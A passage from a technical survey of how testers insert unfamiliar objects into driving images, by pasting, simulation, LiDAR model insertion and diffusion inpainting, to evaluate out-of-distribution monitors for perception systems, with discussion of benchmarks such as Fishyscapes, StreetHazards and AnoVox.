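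Liu and colleagues adjust for perspective. Their component AnomPlacer samples 64 boxes in the drivable area, scales them, and uses them to train a network that proposes positions. Their printed formula for box height is h = H/y, where H is the image height and y is the box's vertical position. They describe nearer boxes as larger, but image coordinates normally count from the top, so y increases towards the car and the formula makes nearer boxes smaller.

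Counting y from the bottom corrects the direction of the scaling, but the boxes are still too small. In an image 1,000 pixels tall, a box 100 pixels from the bottom would be only 10 pixels tall. The printed formula probably lacks a scale factor and a note on where y starts, so a tester should use the flat-road rule instead. Still, some form of perspective scaling seemed to help. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the correlation between one measure of uncertainty on their images and on real ones fell from 0.86 to 0.77.

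Training experiments give better evidence that size matters. Lis and colleagues trained the same obstacle detector twice, once on inserted objects of the right size for their position and once on objects of any size. On real photographs of obstacles, the version trained on correct sizes scored 67%, compared with 56% for the other, on a measure that combines objects found with false alarms. Its per-pixel average precision was slightly lower, at 75% compared with 77%. Detectors trained on arbitrary sizes tended to cover large objects more fully but miss small ones, a weakness that a test full of oversized objects would hide.

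### Ordinary objects in the wrong place

A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but an obstacle in the driving lane, even though it looks the same in both places. Cones are also common in streets, so the segmenter's training images may contain some. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that current training methods leave monitors poorly prepared for such cases. When developers insert only foreign objects, typically from COCO, the monitor can learn to flag unusual texture without learning where things belong.

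Their remedy is Logic-6K, a training set built from Cityscapes alone. They use the Cityscapes labels to collect background objects that don't belong on a road, including ones labelled "static", and paste them at random positions in the road area. The lighting and texture match because the objects come from the same dataset. People then remove images with floating objects or wrong perspective, which leaves just over 6,000 images.

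Adding Logic-6K to two other training sets raised the monitor's AP from 92.1% to 94.1% on RoadAnomaly, a set of real photographs. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it. Mu and colleagues didn't compare Logic-6K with the same number of additional foreign objects, so some of the gain may come from having more data. RoadAnomaly is also a general collection of road anomalies, while testing the argument would require ordinary objects in the wrong place. Logic-6K also has pasted edges, which a monitor could learn to detect.

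A tester can check for the weakness directly by inserting the same cone once on the pavement and once in the lane, scaled to fit each position. If the anomaly scores are the same, the monitor is probably ignoring the layout. An alarm is correct in both images under the OOD rule, because Cityscapes has no class for cones. Under the rule based on unsafe actions, an alarm may be needed only for the cone in the lane. The rules differ even more for a traffic light that has fallen onto the road. The car has to stop, but no alarm is needed under the OOD rule because a traffic light is a known object.

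Yang and colleagues offer a more systematic way to describe what is wrong with a scene. They replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with a randomly chosen kind of object, and had three large vision-language models judge the results by three criteria:

- Location: the object is in an unreasonable place for the scene.
- Size: the object is unreasonably large or small for the scene.
- Co-occurrence: the object could not appear together with another object in the picture.

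An object that fails any one of these criteria counts as out of context. The cone in the lane fails at most on location, while the dolphin fails on location and perhaps co-occurrence. If the tester records which criteria each inserted object fails, they can see which kinds of oddity a monitor responds to. The criteria describe only plausibility, so a cardboard box in the lane might pass all three and still be dangerous.

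The three models gave the same judgement on 73,929 images, and people agreed with that judgement in 95% of a sample of 1,000. Size appears to be the hardest criterion to automate. Yang and colleagues trained smaller models to copy the judgements, and these were 80% accurate on co-occurrence and 75% on location, but only 66% on size. For objects on a flat road, the calculation from camera height is a better check of size.

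## Pasting photographed objects into real images

Once a tester has chosen an object, its position and its size, the easiest way to insert it is to cut it out of one photograph and paste it into another. The cut-out needs a mask, which can come from an annotated dataset, a segmenter, or a web image with a transparent background.

### Combining the two photographs

Combining two images through a mask is called compositing. The new value of each pixel is a weighted average of the two old ones:

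C = α × F + (1 − α) × B

F is the value in the object's photograph, B is the value in the street photograph, and α is the mask value, which runs from 0 (only street) to 1 (only object). In a colour image, the formula applies separately to red, green and blue.

Suppose a pale mattress has a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the road has a brightness of 80. With a hard mask, where α is either 0 or 1, the brightness drops from 200 to 80 between two neighbouring pixels. Real photographs rarely contain such a sudden drop because the lens blurs every edge a little. A soft mask imitates this blur by lowering α gradually. An edge pixel with α = 0.5 gets a brightness of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 140. If α falls from 1 to 0 through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the brightness falls from 200 to 80 through 170, 140 and 110.

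The formula assumes that F shows only the object, which is rarely true at the edge of a cut-out. If the mattress was photographed on a dark carpet with a brightness of 20, an edge pixel that is half mattress and half carpet has a value of 110. Pasting it with α = 0.5 gives 95 instead of 140, so the mattress gets a dark outline. Shrinking the mask by a pixel or two removes most of the outline, but it can also remove thin parts such as chair legs.

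Poisson blending instead preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the pasted region, but shifts their values so that they meet the background smoothly at the boundary. *FLASH* (2026) is a method for pasting defects into photographs of industrial products. It uses the weighted average for small defects, because Poisson blending can make them too faint, and Poisson blending for larger ones, because the weighted average can leave a visible border. In a street scene, Poisson blending may also darken or tint the whole mattress to suit the asphalt around it.

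With a soft mask, scoring the monitor requires a rule for which edge pixels count as the object. *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes*, from the pytorch-ood software library for testing OOD detectors, contains one rule for the public images of Fishyscapes Static. The image files contain only the change to each pixel, C − B, which equals α × (F − B). For the edge pixel with α = 0.5, the change is 60. The code adds these changes to the original Cityscapes photographs and counts every changed pixel as part of the object, even one that is nine tenths road. An object pixel that exactly matches the road in all three colours is unchanged, so it counts as road.

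### How Fishyscapes makes its images

For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues cut objects out of Pascal VOC photographs along the annotators' outlines. They discarded objects that were cut off by the edge of the photograph or too small to see, and pasted the rest into Cityscapes images at random sizes and nearly random positions. To help the objects blend in, they used adjustments from earlier work on augmented reality, but left out those that need a 3D model of the object, such as adapting shadows and lighting.

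Blum and colleagues also added synthetic fog to some of the images, mainly to prevent cheating. Participants have access to the original Cityscapes photographs, so they could write a program that compares each test image with its original and flags whatever changed. Fog changes the street scene too, so a simple comparison no longer singles out the pasted object. But the fog covers only the street scene and not the object, so a cow pasted far down a foggy road may look clearer than the buildings beside it. A monitor could respond to that contrast instead of to the cow.

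Fishyscapes Web uses objects from the internet. A script uses a list of keywords to search for recently uploaded images with transparent backgrounds and discards small ones. The only manual step is removing unsuitable images, such as those with decorative borders. Web images vary more in colour than Pascal VOC photographs, so Blum and colleagues adjusted them further. In the June 2019 version, they added motion blur, depth blur and glow, and used a new method of colour matching.

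| Step | Fault it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Soften the edge of the mask | Hard outline | Traces of the object's old background |
| Move the object's brightness towards the average of the pixels it covers | Object far too bright or dark for its surroundings | Light falling on the object from the wrong side |
| Match the object's colours to those of the street image | Colours unlike the camera's | Tints that a real object would not have |
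| Add radial motion blur | Sharp object in a picture from a moving car | Blur that may not fit the car's actual speed |
| Add depth blur based on position in the image | Distant object that is too sharp | Wrong blur where position is a poor guide to distance |
| Add colour noise | Patch that is smoother than the rest of the image | Noise that may differ from the camera's |
| Add glow | Bright object without the effects of overexposure | No light cast on nearby surfaces |

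None of these steps adds a shadow. A real mattress darkens the road along its lower edge, and without that dark strip a pasted one seems to float. The direction of the light is harder to correct. If the sun shines from the left in the street image and from the right in the object's photograph, the wrong side of the object is bright, and changing its average brightness doesn't fix this. The viewpoint can also be wrong, since people often photograph a chair from close by and above, while a car's camera would see it from further away and at a flatter angle.

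A tester could paint a shadow by hand, but the shadow would change road pixels outside the object's mask. Those pixels belong to neither the unfamiliar object nor the untouched street, so excluding them from the score is safest.

### Keeping developers from tuning to the test

A public test set lets developers adjust a monitor until it does well on those particular images. Blum and colleagues therefore published only 30 images of Fishyscapes Static and kept 1,000 hidden, with no objects in common between the two sets. They published so few because developers could otherwise learn the benchmark's way of sizing, placing and adjusting objects.

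The thirty public images can still help developers choose a monitor's settings, but they give a poor estimate of its score on the hidden images. In one experiment, Blum and colleagues slightly altered each input image before a monitor scored it. This raised the monitor's AP from 36.0% to 39.2% on the public images and from 52.5% to 55.4% on the hidden ones. The gains were almost the same, although the scores on the two sets differed by about 16 percentage points.

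Participants had to submit an executable program instead of its predictions, because to produce predictions themselves they would have needed the hidden images, which they could have inspected or labelled. The organisers could also test old monitors on objects collected after submission. But developers can't see which hidden objects their monitor missed, which makes faults harder to fix.

Fishyscapes Web was meant to add protection by introducing new objects every three months. The updates continued until at least October 2020. Wizwand's *Anomaly Segmentation on Fishyscapes Web Oct. 2020 v1 (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists seven monitors for that version, the best with an AP of 64%. It is unclear whether a later version followed. A developer who tests on the October 2020 version today is using a fixed, six-year-old set, without the protection that regular updates were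 meant to give.

Fishyscapes Static has never had that protection, but researchers still use it. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.3% and a false positive rate of 0.27% on it, which leaves little room to separate the best monitors. The same method reached an AP of 93.1% on the benchmark's real photographs, so traces of pasting alone can't explain its high score on Static.

These safeguards keep the test images secret, but not the method used to make them. Anyone can cut out other objects, apply similar adjustments and train a monitor on the resulting images. Testing that monitor on the hidden images can then show that it detects new objects when they are pasted in, but not that it would detect objects that were in the scene when the photo was taken.

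### Checking that other detections stay the same

MetaOD (Wang and Su, 2020) pastes objects into images to test object detectors directly, without a safety monitor. It uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs for two related inputs agree in the expected way. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input, so nobody has to label the street photographs.

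MetaOD extracts objects from images, selects some of them and inserts them into background images. It then runs the detector on each image before and after the insertion. If D(x) is the set of detections in the original image, D(x′) is the set in the edited image, and N is the set of detections on the inserted object, the detector passes when:

D(x′) without N = D(x)

For example, suppose a detector finds three cars and a pedestrian in a photograph. After the tester pastes a suitcase onto an empty stretch of pavement, the detector should still find all four. If it no longer finds the pedestrian, it fails the test. The suitcase must not cover the pedestrian, because then the detector could be right to miss the pedestrian.

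Wang and Su tested four commercial detection services and four pretrained models, and found tens of thousands of failures. That count is hard to interpret, because it depends on how many images they generated as well as on how good the detectors were. They also retrained a model on images that had caused errors, which raised its mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy averaged over object classes, from 9.3 to 10.5 out of 100. The gain was small and started from a low base, but it suggests that at least some of the failures reflected real weaknesses.

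MetaOD ignores detections on the inserted object, so a detector that labels a tiger "person" or misses it entirely still passes if it finds everything else. A monitor tested under the OOD rule has to raise an alarm in both cases. The metamorphic rule also passes a detector that misses the same pedestrian before and after the insertion, since the two outputs agree.

A tester who pastes a tiger into a street can combine the two checks by recording whether the monitor flags the tiger and whether the detector loses a pedestrian elsewhere in the image. A lost pedestrian is an out-of-model-scope error, so it belongs in the column for unsafe outputs even if the vehicle would have handled the tiger safely. If the monitor produces pixel scores, the tester can also check whether the scores far from the tiger stay the same. Large changes there would make it hard to tell which part of the scene triggered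 the monitor.

*Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) argues that a failure on an unrealistic image may not reflect a detector's ability. It proposes reconstructing vehicles in 3D from real photographs and fitting them into empty spaces in a photograph according to its perspective. Wang, Yang and Shao (2021) instead removed an object from each image. This avoids badly lit insertions, but the patch that fills the gap can also have faults.

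### Traces that give the object away

Realism matters more in a monitor test, because the monitor is meant to detect what looks unusual. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argue in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* (2019) that cutting and pasting makes the task too easy, because it can leave edge effects, unnatural orientation and lighting that doesn't match the scene. They note that methods for detecting manipulated images already pick up such signs. In their own dataset, StreetHazards, they avoid pasting by rendering the objects and the street together.

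They didn't measure how much these traces helped the monitors, but the Fishyscapes results give an indication. The table compares AP on the March and June 2019 versions of Fishyscapes Web, before and after Blum and colleagues improved the blending. The density monitors check whether a segmenter's activations resemble those from its training images.

| Monitor | March 2019 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
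| Learned density, several layers | 78.9% | 41.9% |
| Learned density, one layer | 61.2% | 30.4% |
| Density from nearest neighbours | 50.4% | 36.5% |
| Disagreement between repeated predictions | 52.1% | 54.7% |
| Highest class probability | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Random scores | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The objects also changed between the versions, so the blending may not account for the whole drop. But if the June objects had been harder, the other monitors should have got worse too, and they didn't. Most likely, the density monitors had been responding largely to the look of the pasted patches. In March, the best monitor would have seemed far ahead of the others, and a developer might have chosen it for that reason.

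*The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) isolates the effect of the edge in deepfakes, which are manipulated images of people. In one test, only the brightness of the face area was changed. With a hard-edged mask, a deepfake detector reached an AUROC above 96% after a 10% change in brightness. With a blurred mask, it needed a change of about 60% to do as well. Deepfake detectors are trained to detect manipulation, so they are probably more sensitive to edges than a monitor trained only on unedited street images. However, training on pasted objects could make a monitor sensitive to edges in the same way.

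A tester can get a first impression of this sensitivity from the public Fishyscapes images, which pytorch-ood provides in three versions described as "not blended", "slightly blended" and "well blended". If a monitor's score falls sharply as the blending improves, the monitor may be relying on traces of the pasting, although the tester should check that all three versions contain the same objects. A stronger check is to paste known objects, such as cars, by the same method and see whether the monitor flags those too. Fishyscapes Web has included such objects since January 2020.

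Pasting usually leaves traces that make an object easier to notice, so a miss is stronger evidence about the monitor than a detection. A monitor that misses a pasted mattress despite its odd edge and missing shadow may well miss a real one, but if it flags the mattress, the tester can't tell whether it reacted to the object or to the traces. Misses can be weaker evidence when the object has been adjusted to fit the scene, since matching a white mattress to dark asphalt may make it less visible than a real one. It helps to look at the missed images before counting them against the monitor.

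Pasting also has practical advantages that the objection doesn't affect. Photographs of almost any object already exist, while detailed 3D models are much scarcer. The cut-out also provides the mask, and every pixel outside it stays exactly as the camera recorded it unless the tester adds fog or a shadow. A simulator renders the whole street, so a monitor may raise alarms about the scenery before any unfamiliar object appears.

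## Rendering objects in a simulator

A simulator stores a street as 3D shapes with materials, light sources and a camera position. For each pixel, the renderer finds the surface nearest to the camera along that line of sight and calculates the pixel's colour from the surface's material and the light that reaches it. If a tester adds a 3D model of a mattress, the sun that lights the road also lights the mattress, the mattress casts a shadow, and a parked car hides any part of the mattress behind it. The renderer can also output a second image that records which object each pixel belongs to. This gives an exact mask of each object, even for thin parts such as chair legs.

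The tester can also run the same drive with and without the mattress, keeping the route, weather and traffic the same. As the car approaches, the mattress grows from a few pixels to thousands, so the tester can measure how far the car is from the mattress when the monitor first raises an alarm.

Rendering also has drawbacks. Every object needs a 3D model, and Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) collected and processed 178 of them by hand for *AnoVox*. A larger problem is that rendered asphalt, trees and sky all differ from what a camera records, so a segmenter trained on Cityscapes faces a domain shift in every pixel. Researchers usually avoid this by training the segmenter on images from the same simulator. But they are then testing the monitor on a model that will never be used in a real car, and the result is useful only if the monitor behaves similarly on the model that will.

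### StreetHazards

Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. They spent several months customising both programs so they could insert foreign objects and re-render the scene around them. The 250 objects, including a sheep, came from two libraries of 3D models.

The segmenter learned 12 classes from 5,125 images of three simulated towns. A fourth town supplied 1,031 validation images without foreign objects. The 1,500 test images contain foreign objects and come from a fifth and a sixth town, so both the objects and the streets are new to the segmenter. A false alarm about an unusual building would lower the score on familiar streets too, but new streets may cause more of these alarms. The validation images can help separate the effect of new streets from that of new objects, because they also show an unfamiliar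 town and every alarm on them is false.

The table shows the 2019 baseline results.

| Monitor | AP | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 6.6% | 87.7% | 33.7% |
| Highest class probability after smoothing the predictions | 6.5% | 88.1% | 29.9% |
| Disagreement between repeated predictions | 7.5% | 69.9% | 79.4% |
| Probability of the "background" class | 4.5% | 58.6% | 69.0% |
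| Learned confidence score | 1.5% | 65.7% | 68.4% |
| Error in reconstructing the image | 2.2% | 66.1% | 91.7% |

The monitor based on disagreement between repeated predictions had the best AP but the second-worst FPR95. It and the highest-probability monitor both gave many false alarms along the edges of ordinary objects, where the segmenter's probabilities shift gradually from one class to the next.

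Even the better FPR95 values may be too favourable. To save memory, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated each measure one image at a time and averaged the results. Their FPR95 therefore uses a different threshold for every image, while a monitor in a vehicle normally has to use one threshold for all images.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the dataset is still in use. *VOLA* (2026) trains a perception model in CARLA to predict driving-related attributes for every pixel and uses StreetHazards to test its predictions on unfamiliar objects, without a monitor. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) criticise StreetHazards for placing unrealistic objects where they don't matter for driving. They chose AnoVox for their own tests because it puts objects on relevant parts of the road.

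### Training and testing in the same simulator

AnoVox also uses CARLA. In each 20-second drive, the car follows a set route until it meets an object such as a cow or an old television, usually near the centre of a lane. The traffic lights on its route stay green so that it reaches the object in time. Other cars would queue behind the object and block the way, so the software reroutes them. Rerouting changes how they drive, so Bogdoll and colleagues label these cars separately to let testers exclude them from the score.

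The main difference from earlier datasets is the training data. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that the training data should define what is unfamiliar, because an object outside the Cityscapes classes may still appear in Cityscapes images. In a simulator, they can guarantee that an unfamiliar object, such as a cow, appears in no training image. The same engine renders both the cow and the training streets, so a monitor can't recognise the cow by a difference in rendering.

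Two detectors of unfamiliar objects performed poorly after training on 2,975 normal frames, the size of the Cityscapes training set. RbA, a camera method that looks for regions rejected by every known class, reached an AP of 0.7% and an AUROC of 57%, although it had achieved an FPR95 below 12% on three benchmarks of real photographs. The other method used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and its AUROC of 43% was worse than guessing.

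Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Bogdoll and colleagues projected the anomaly scores into a 3D grid of half-metre cubes, in which unfamiliar objects are much rarer than in the images. They report higher scores from evaluating the sensor data directly. They also mention the many small objects and the many frames with no object. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed, so it is weak evidence that RbA's earlier results depended on differences in image style.

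Genilotti and colleagues got much better results on 1,850 AnoVox frames. They tested eight anomaly detectors, most of them developed for inspecting industrial products, and trained them only on normal frames. PatchCore compares small patches of an image with stored patches from normal images. With one backbone, it separated images with and without unfamiliar objects almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but its AP for locating the object's pixels was only 0.02. The best AP any detector achieved for locating objects was 0.68. Even Dinomaly, one of the strongest at this task, tended to miss small or distant objects and had trouble on curves.

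Genilotti and colleagues say PatchCore localises poorly because it lacks information about where in the image a patch belongs. It may instead have responded to something else in those frames. The test had only ten road scenes, and the stretch of road where the object stood may have looked different from the rest. Rendering the same frames without the object would settle this, because if the image scores stayed high, the object wasn't what raised them.

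*SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) includes such pairs in a dataset of dangerous behaviour. Each kind of danger has a matching normal clip, rendered in the same setting. In one pair, a dog runs away from its owner in the first clip and stays on its lead in the second. None of 11 video anomaly detectors exceeded an AUROC of 57.2% on the full test set, which also includes other normal footage and a few real clips. The danger is in the behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects, but the same pairing would work for an object such as a mattress.

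### Putting 3D models into real recordings

A tester can keep the real street and render only the object. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) does this with LiDAR scans, which are sets of 3D points instead of images. It uses 29 kinds of object from ModelNet, a library of 3D models, including bathtubs, sofas and wardrobes. It leaves out objects that already appear in driving data, such as cars and people, and shrinks some of the rest to resemble debris.

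They first cover the model's surface with points and place it on the road or another flat surface. They then project the object and the scan onto a grid whose rows correspond to the sensor's laser beams, and keep only the point nearest to the sensor in each cell. This removes the street points behind the object and the points on its far side, and leaves the remaining object points in the same line pattern as a real scan.

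Each LiDAR point also has an intensity, which is the strength of the returning pulse. Mosco and colleagues calculate it as

i = ρ × cos θ / d²

where ρ is the reflectivity of the material, θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance. Surfaces that face away from the sensor get zero. A wooden wardrobe with a reflectivity of 0.4, facing the sensor from 10 m away, gets 0.4 × 1 / 100 = 0.004. At 20 m it gets 0.001, and turning it by 60 degrees halves either value. The last step scales these values to the average intensity of the scan and adds a little noise.

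Most of these steps have a camera equivalent.

| Step | In a LiDAR scan | In a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Position and size | Place the model on points labelled as road | Place it on the road and scale it for distance |
| Occlusion | Keep the nearest point in each direction | Compare the object's distance with a depth map of the street |
| Sensor pattern | Keep points that lie on the sensor's beams | Match the camera's resolution, blur, distortion and noise |
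| Brightness | Calculate it from material, angle and distance | Estimate the light in the street and shade the object with it |
| Shadow | Remove the points behind the object | Darken the road where the object blocks the sun |

The last two steps are harder with a camera than with LiDAR. A LiDAR sensor emits its own light, so the direction of the light is known. The light in a photograph comes from the sun, the sky and nearby surfaces, and the tester has to estimate it from the image. The shadow in a LiDAR scan also lies directly behind the object, while a shadow cast by the sun can fall to the side, where the camera sees it.

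Mosco and colleagues applied the method to three collections of real scans and made two versions of each. In the simpler version, about 40% of scans contain one inserted object. In the second version, about 60% contain one to four, and most of these sets also allow objects on surfaces such as pavements. Unfamiliar objects are far more common in both versions than on real roads. AP rises with the share of unfamiliar points, which Mosco and colleagues suggest may explain why AP was often higher in the second version.

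They compared their own detector, LIDO, with several others, including an ensemble of three networks. On the test set of STU, a collection of scans with real unfamiliar objects, LIDO reached an AP of 15.0% and the ensemble 5.2%. LIDO also did better on scans from a 64-beam sensor with single objects inserted, at 10.6% against 6.2%. With a 32-beam sensor, however, the ensemble reached 18.3% and LIDO 6.8%. The sensors and streets differ between these sets, so the insertion may not have caused the reversal. But a tester who used only the 32-beam set would have chosen the ensemble over LIDO, although LIDO did better on real objects.

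### Tests in which the car reacts

A simulator also allows closed-loop tests, like the one in which Guerin and colleagues had a simulated car brake for a pedestrian. The simulator renders an image, the perception model and the monitor process it, the car brakes or steers, and the simulator renders the next image from the car's new position. Pasting is poorly suited to this because the tester can't prepare the images before knowing what the car will do. The objects also need physical properties. In AnoVox, for example, the simulator calculates the collision when the car reaches an object.

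*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses closed-loop simulation in CARLA to search for conditions that lead to hazards. It includes 175 image perturbations in 15 categories, each with several levels of intensity. There are about 15,000 possible pairs, and applying two perturbations in a different order can change the outcome. Simulating a drive for every combination would take too long.

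SiMOOD narrows the search with a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of candidates, keeps the ones that score best, and recombines and alters them to make the next set. Each candidate is a combination of perturbations, which the software applies to every frame while the simulated car drives. In scenarios such as emergency braking, *SiMOOD* reports finding a set of hazards at least ten times faster.

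Some hazards needed only one perturbation. The car crashed into a fallen tree that the object detector had missed, and it hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke. Condensed water on the lens caused a false detection. Others appeared only when two perturbations occurred together. The detector found a pedestrian under either one alone but could miss the same pedestrian under both, even when each was weaker than before.

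Of these examples, only the fallen tree is an object. Most of the perturbations change the whole image, and they come largely from earlier work on camera faults and image corruption. SiMOOD therefore mainly tests domain shift, and a tester who wants a mattress in the lane has to add a 3D model to the scene. The paired effects still matter for inserted objects. A monitor that flags a mattress in clear weather may miss it in light smoke with a wet lens, so some insertions are worth repeating under mild versions of both effects.

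The study used one object detector, YOLOv6, and variations of one scenario. The hazards that Ferreira and colleagues describe are failures of that detector. They show where a monitor should raise an alarm, but not whether any monitor would. To measure safety gain, a tester could switch on a monitor and repeat the drives that ended in a crash. The tester would also need to repeat the harmless drives to measure the availability cost. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) similarly combines image perturbations with evolutionary search, for several simulators.

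### Making rendered images look real

In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) reduce the difference between rendered and camera images by keeping only the simulator's label map, which gives the class of every pixel. A generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images, then draws a new street from the map. They trained the GAN on Cityscapes, so a simulated American suburb looks like a European city in the generated image.

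A search algorithm then moves the simulated car to find varied scenes in which a segmenter recognises cars poorly. Retraining the segmenter on the resulting images improved its accuracy by 8 percentage points, which suggests the images were realistic enough to be useful. The experiment didn't include a monitor.

This method would be difficult to use for unfamiliar objects. The GAN learned to generate images from Cityscapes labels, which have no class for a sofa, so it would probably turn the sofa's outline into something else. Attaoui and colleagues also warn that the GAN's image may not match the label map even for familiar classes, and that only a person can reliably tell. In a monitor test, a mismatch would make the mask wrong.

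Nguyen and colleagues tried a different tool, Cosmos Transfer, to make their finished CARLA clips more photorealistic. They decided against it because it damaged physical interactions in the clips, such as contact between people and objects. In both cases, adding realism risked losing the exact control that is the main reason to use a simulator.

### Simulators that generate the scene

Some newer simulators use a world model instead of a hand-built 3D scene. A world model is a generative model trained to predict how a scene will look as time passes and the viewer moves. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, describes a world model for driving that generates camera and LiDAR data. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and can produce events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According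 to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), Waymo uses it to train its driving technology on rare situations.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* presents the successor as the company's most realistic world model so far. The model generates scenes from text and image prompts and lets users move through them in real time. It isn't specific to driving, and Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* that only selected testers had access when it launched in October 2026.

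World models would let a tester add an elephant to a drive without a 3D model of one. However, the claims about what these models can generate come from their developers. Besides a convincing elephant, a tester needs a drive that is repeatable and physically plausible. When Nguyen and colleagues tried two video generators, Sora and Veo 3, for their dataset, complex scenes broke the laws of physics in unpredictable ways. World models built for driving may do better, but a tester would have to check.

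A conventional renderer can also produce the object's mask from the 3D scene, but a model that generates pixels directly has no 3D scene to use. The tester could outline the elephant with a second model, but any errors in that outline will be counted as the monitor's errors.

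## Generating objects inside real images with diffusion models

A diffusion model can inpaint an unfamiliar object directly into a real photograph without needing a 3D model or a photograph of the object. The rest of the photograph can stay unchanged, although the software around the model determines how much of it does.

### How diffusion inpainting works

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to images and having the model predict that noise. A noisy version of an image z is

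z_t = a × z + b × ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is pure noise, and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. A model that can predict ε at every level can also run the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise it predicts, and repeats this a few dozen times until a clean image remains.

A text prompt steers the predictions. At each step the model predicts the noise once without the prompt (ε_0) and once with it (ε_p), then exaggerates the difference:

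ε_used = ε_0 + w × (ε_p − ε_0)

The number w is the guidance scale. Higher values make the image match the prompt more closely, but very high values tend to oversaturate the colours.

In inpainting, only the marked region starts as noise. The model also receives the surrounding image at every step, so the generated content continues the asphalt around it and roughly matches the scene's lighting.

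Stable Diffusion, the open-weight generator behind most published tests of this kind, works on a compressed copy of the image, with one cell for each block of 8 × 8 pixels. Compressing and expanding the image can alter fine detail even outside the marked region. Compression also makes small objects hard to generate, because a sofa 20 pixels tall covers only two or three rows of cells. Yang and colleagues found that the plain method worked poorly for small objects, so they cropped the photograph around the region, inpainted the crop and scaled the result back to its original size.

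### One photograph through the POC pipeline

de Jorge and colleagues call their pipeline Placing Objects in Context (POC). It combines Stable Diffusion with Grounded SAM, an open-vocabulary segmenter in which one model, Grounding DINO, finds the object named in a text and another traces its outline. To put a dumped sofa into a Cityscapes photograph, the software works through six steps:

1. Grounded SAM finds the road, and the software picks a random box on it.
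2. The software crops a square around the box.
3. Stable Diffusion inpaints the box with the prompt "A good photo of sofa dumped on the street".
4. Grounded SAM searches the edited region for the sofa and returns its mask. It searches only this region because it often marked other things by mistake when given the full photograph.
5. If Grounded SAM finds no sofa, the software rejects the image.
6. Otherwise, the software blends the sofa into the original photograph through a softened mask.

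The last step uses the same weighted average as pasting:

x_new = (1 − m) × x + m × x̃

Here x is the original photograph, x̃ is the inpainted one, and m is the mask after a Gaussian blur, which spreads the mask's edge over several pixels. Away from the sofa, m is 0, so the final image has the original pixels. This undoes changes that Stable Diffusion sometimes makes to road texture and lane markings.

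Generated objects are easier to blend into an image than pasted ones because the model creates them within the scene, so they have no old background around their edges. Their lighting usually fits too, which de Jorge and colleagues noticed most clearly in night scenes. The model also adjusts an object's size to some extent. In the same region, it makes a bird much smaller than a rubbish bin, although objects tend to fill the space available.

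The softened mask cuts off shadows. Suppose the road has a brightness of 80 and the generated shadow a brightness of 40. Right beside the sofa, where the mask value m might be 0.4, the blended brightness is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. A few pixels further out, m is 0 and the brightness is back to 80, even if the generated shadow was a metre long. The softened mask also makes thin parts mostly transparent. If a chair leg is 4 pixels wide and the blur has a standard deviation of 4 pixels, m never exceeds 0.38 on the leg. A narrower blur would make the leg more opaque but cut off even more of the shadow.

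de Jorge and colleagues also tried running the blended photograph through an image-to-image model, which redraws a whole picture, with an empty prompt. They asked people to compare the results. In 71% of cases the extra pass brought no clear improvement, in 25% it added faults that made the image much less realistic, and in only 4% did people prefer it. It made the lettering on a perfume shop and the words "Hotel Austria" on a road sign illegible. They left the pass out.

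The study measured realism, but the damage would also affect a monitor test. If the monitor flags a road sign that the editing garbled, the test counts a false alarm because the sign lies outside the sofa's mask.

An editor that takes only an instruction, with no marked region, can change even more of the street scene. When de Jorge and colleagues tried one such editor, InstructPix2Pix, it tended to replace existing things instead of adding new ones. The new object often replaced the Mercedes star on the recording car's bonnet, and when they cropped out the bonnet, it replaced the edge of the pavement.

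### Keeping the whole generated patch

Loiseau and colleagues also inpaint a crop, but they paste the whole crop back into the photograph. They choose a square box between a quarter and half as tall as the photograph, then take a crop 1.5 times as wide and high, centred on the box. They resize the crop to 512 × 512 pixels and turn only the box into noise, so the border gives the model context. The prompt is "A photo of an [object]", with a guidance scale of 15, twice the default of 7.5. After inpainting, they scale the crop back to its original size before pasting it in.

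This can leave a visible square around the object. To remove it, they add noise again and denoise at a strength of 0.65, with the default guidance. Strength sets how much noise the second pass starts from. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, 0.65 corresponds to an a of roughly 0.34 and a b of roughly 0.94, so the pass starts mostly from noise and can redraw a good deal of detail. The main text understates the amount of noise by calling it "light".

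The two pipelines differ most in what happens to the road around the object. The pasted patch covers between 7% and 28% of a 2,048 × 1,024-pixel Cityscapes photograph. At the largest size, Loiseau and colleagues shrink a 768-pixel crop to 512 pixels and enlarge it again, which blurs the road as well as the sofa. The mask labels that road as normal street, so any reaction to the blur counts as a false alarm. POC restores the original road almost up to the sofa's edge but loses most of the shadow that the other pipeline keeps.

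A tester who wants the shadow can keep the whole patch and exclude its non-object pixels from the score, but the test then ignores false alarms close to the object.

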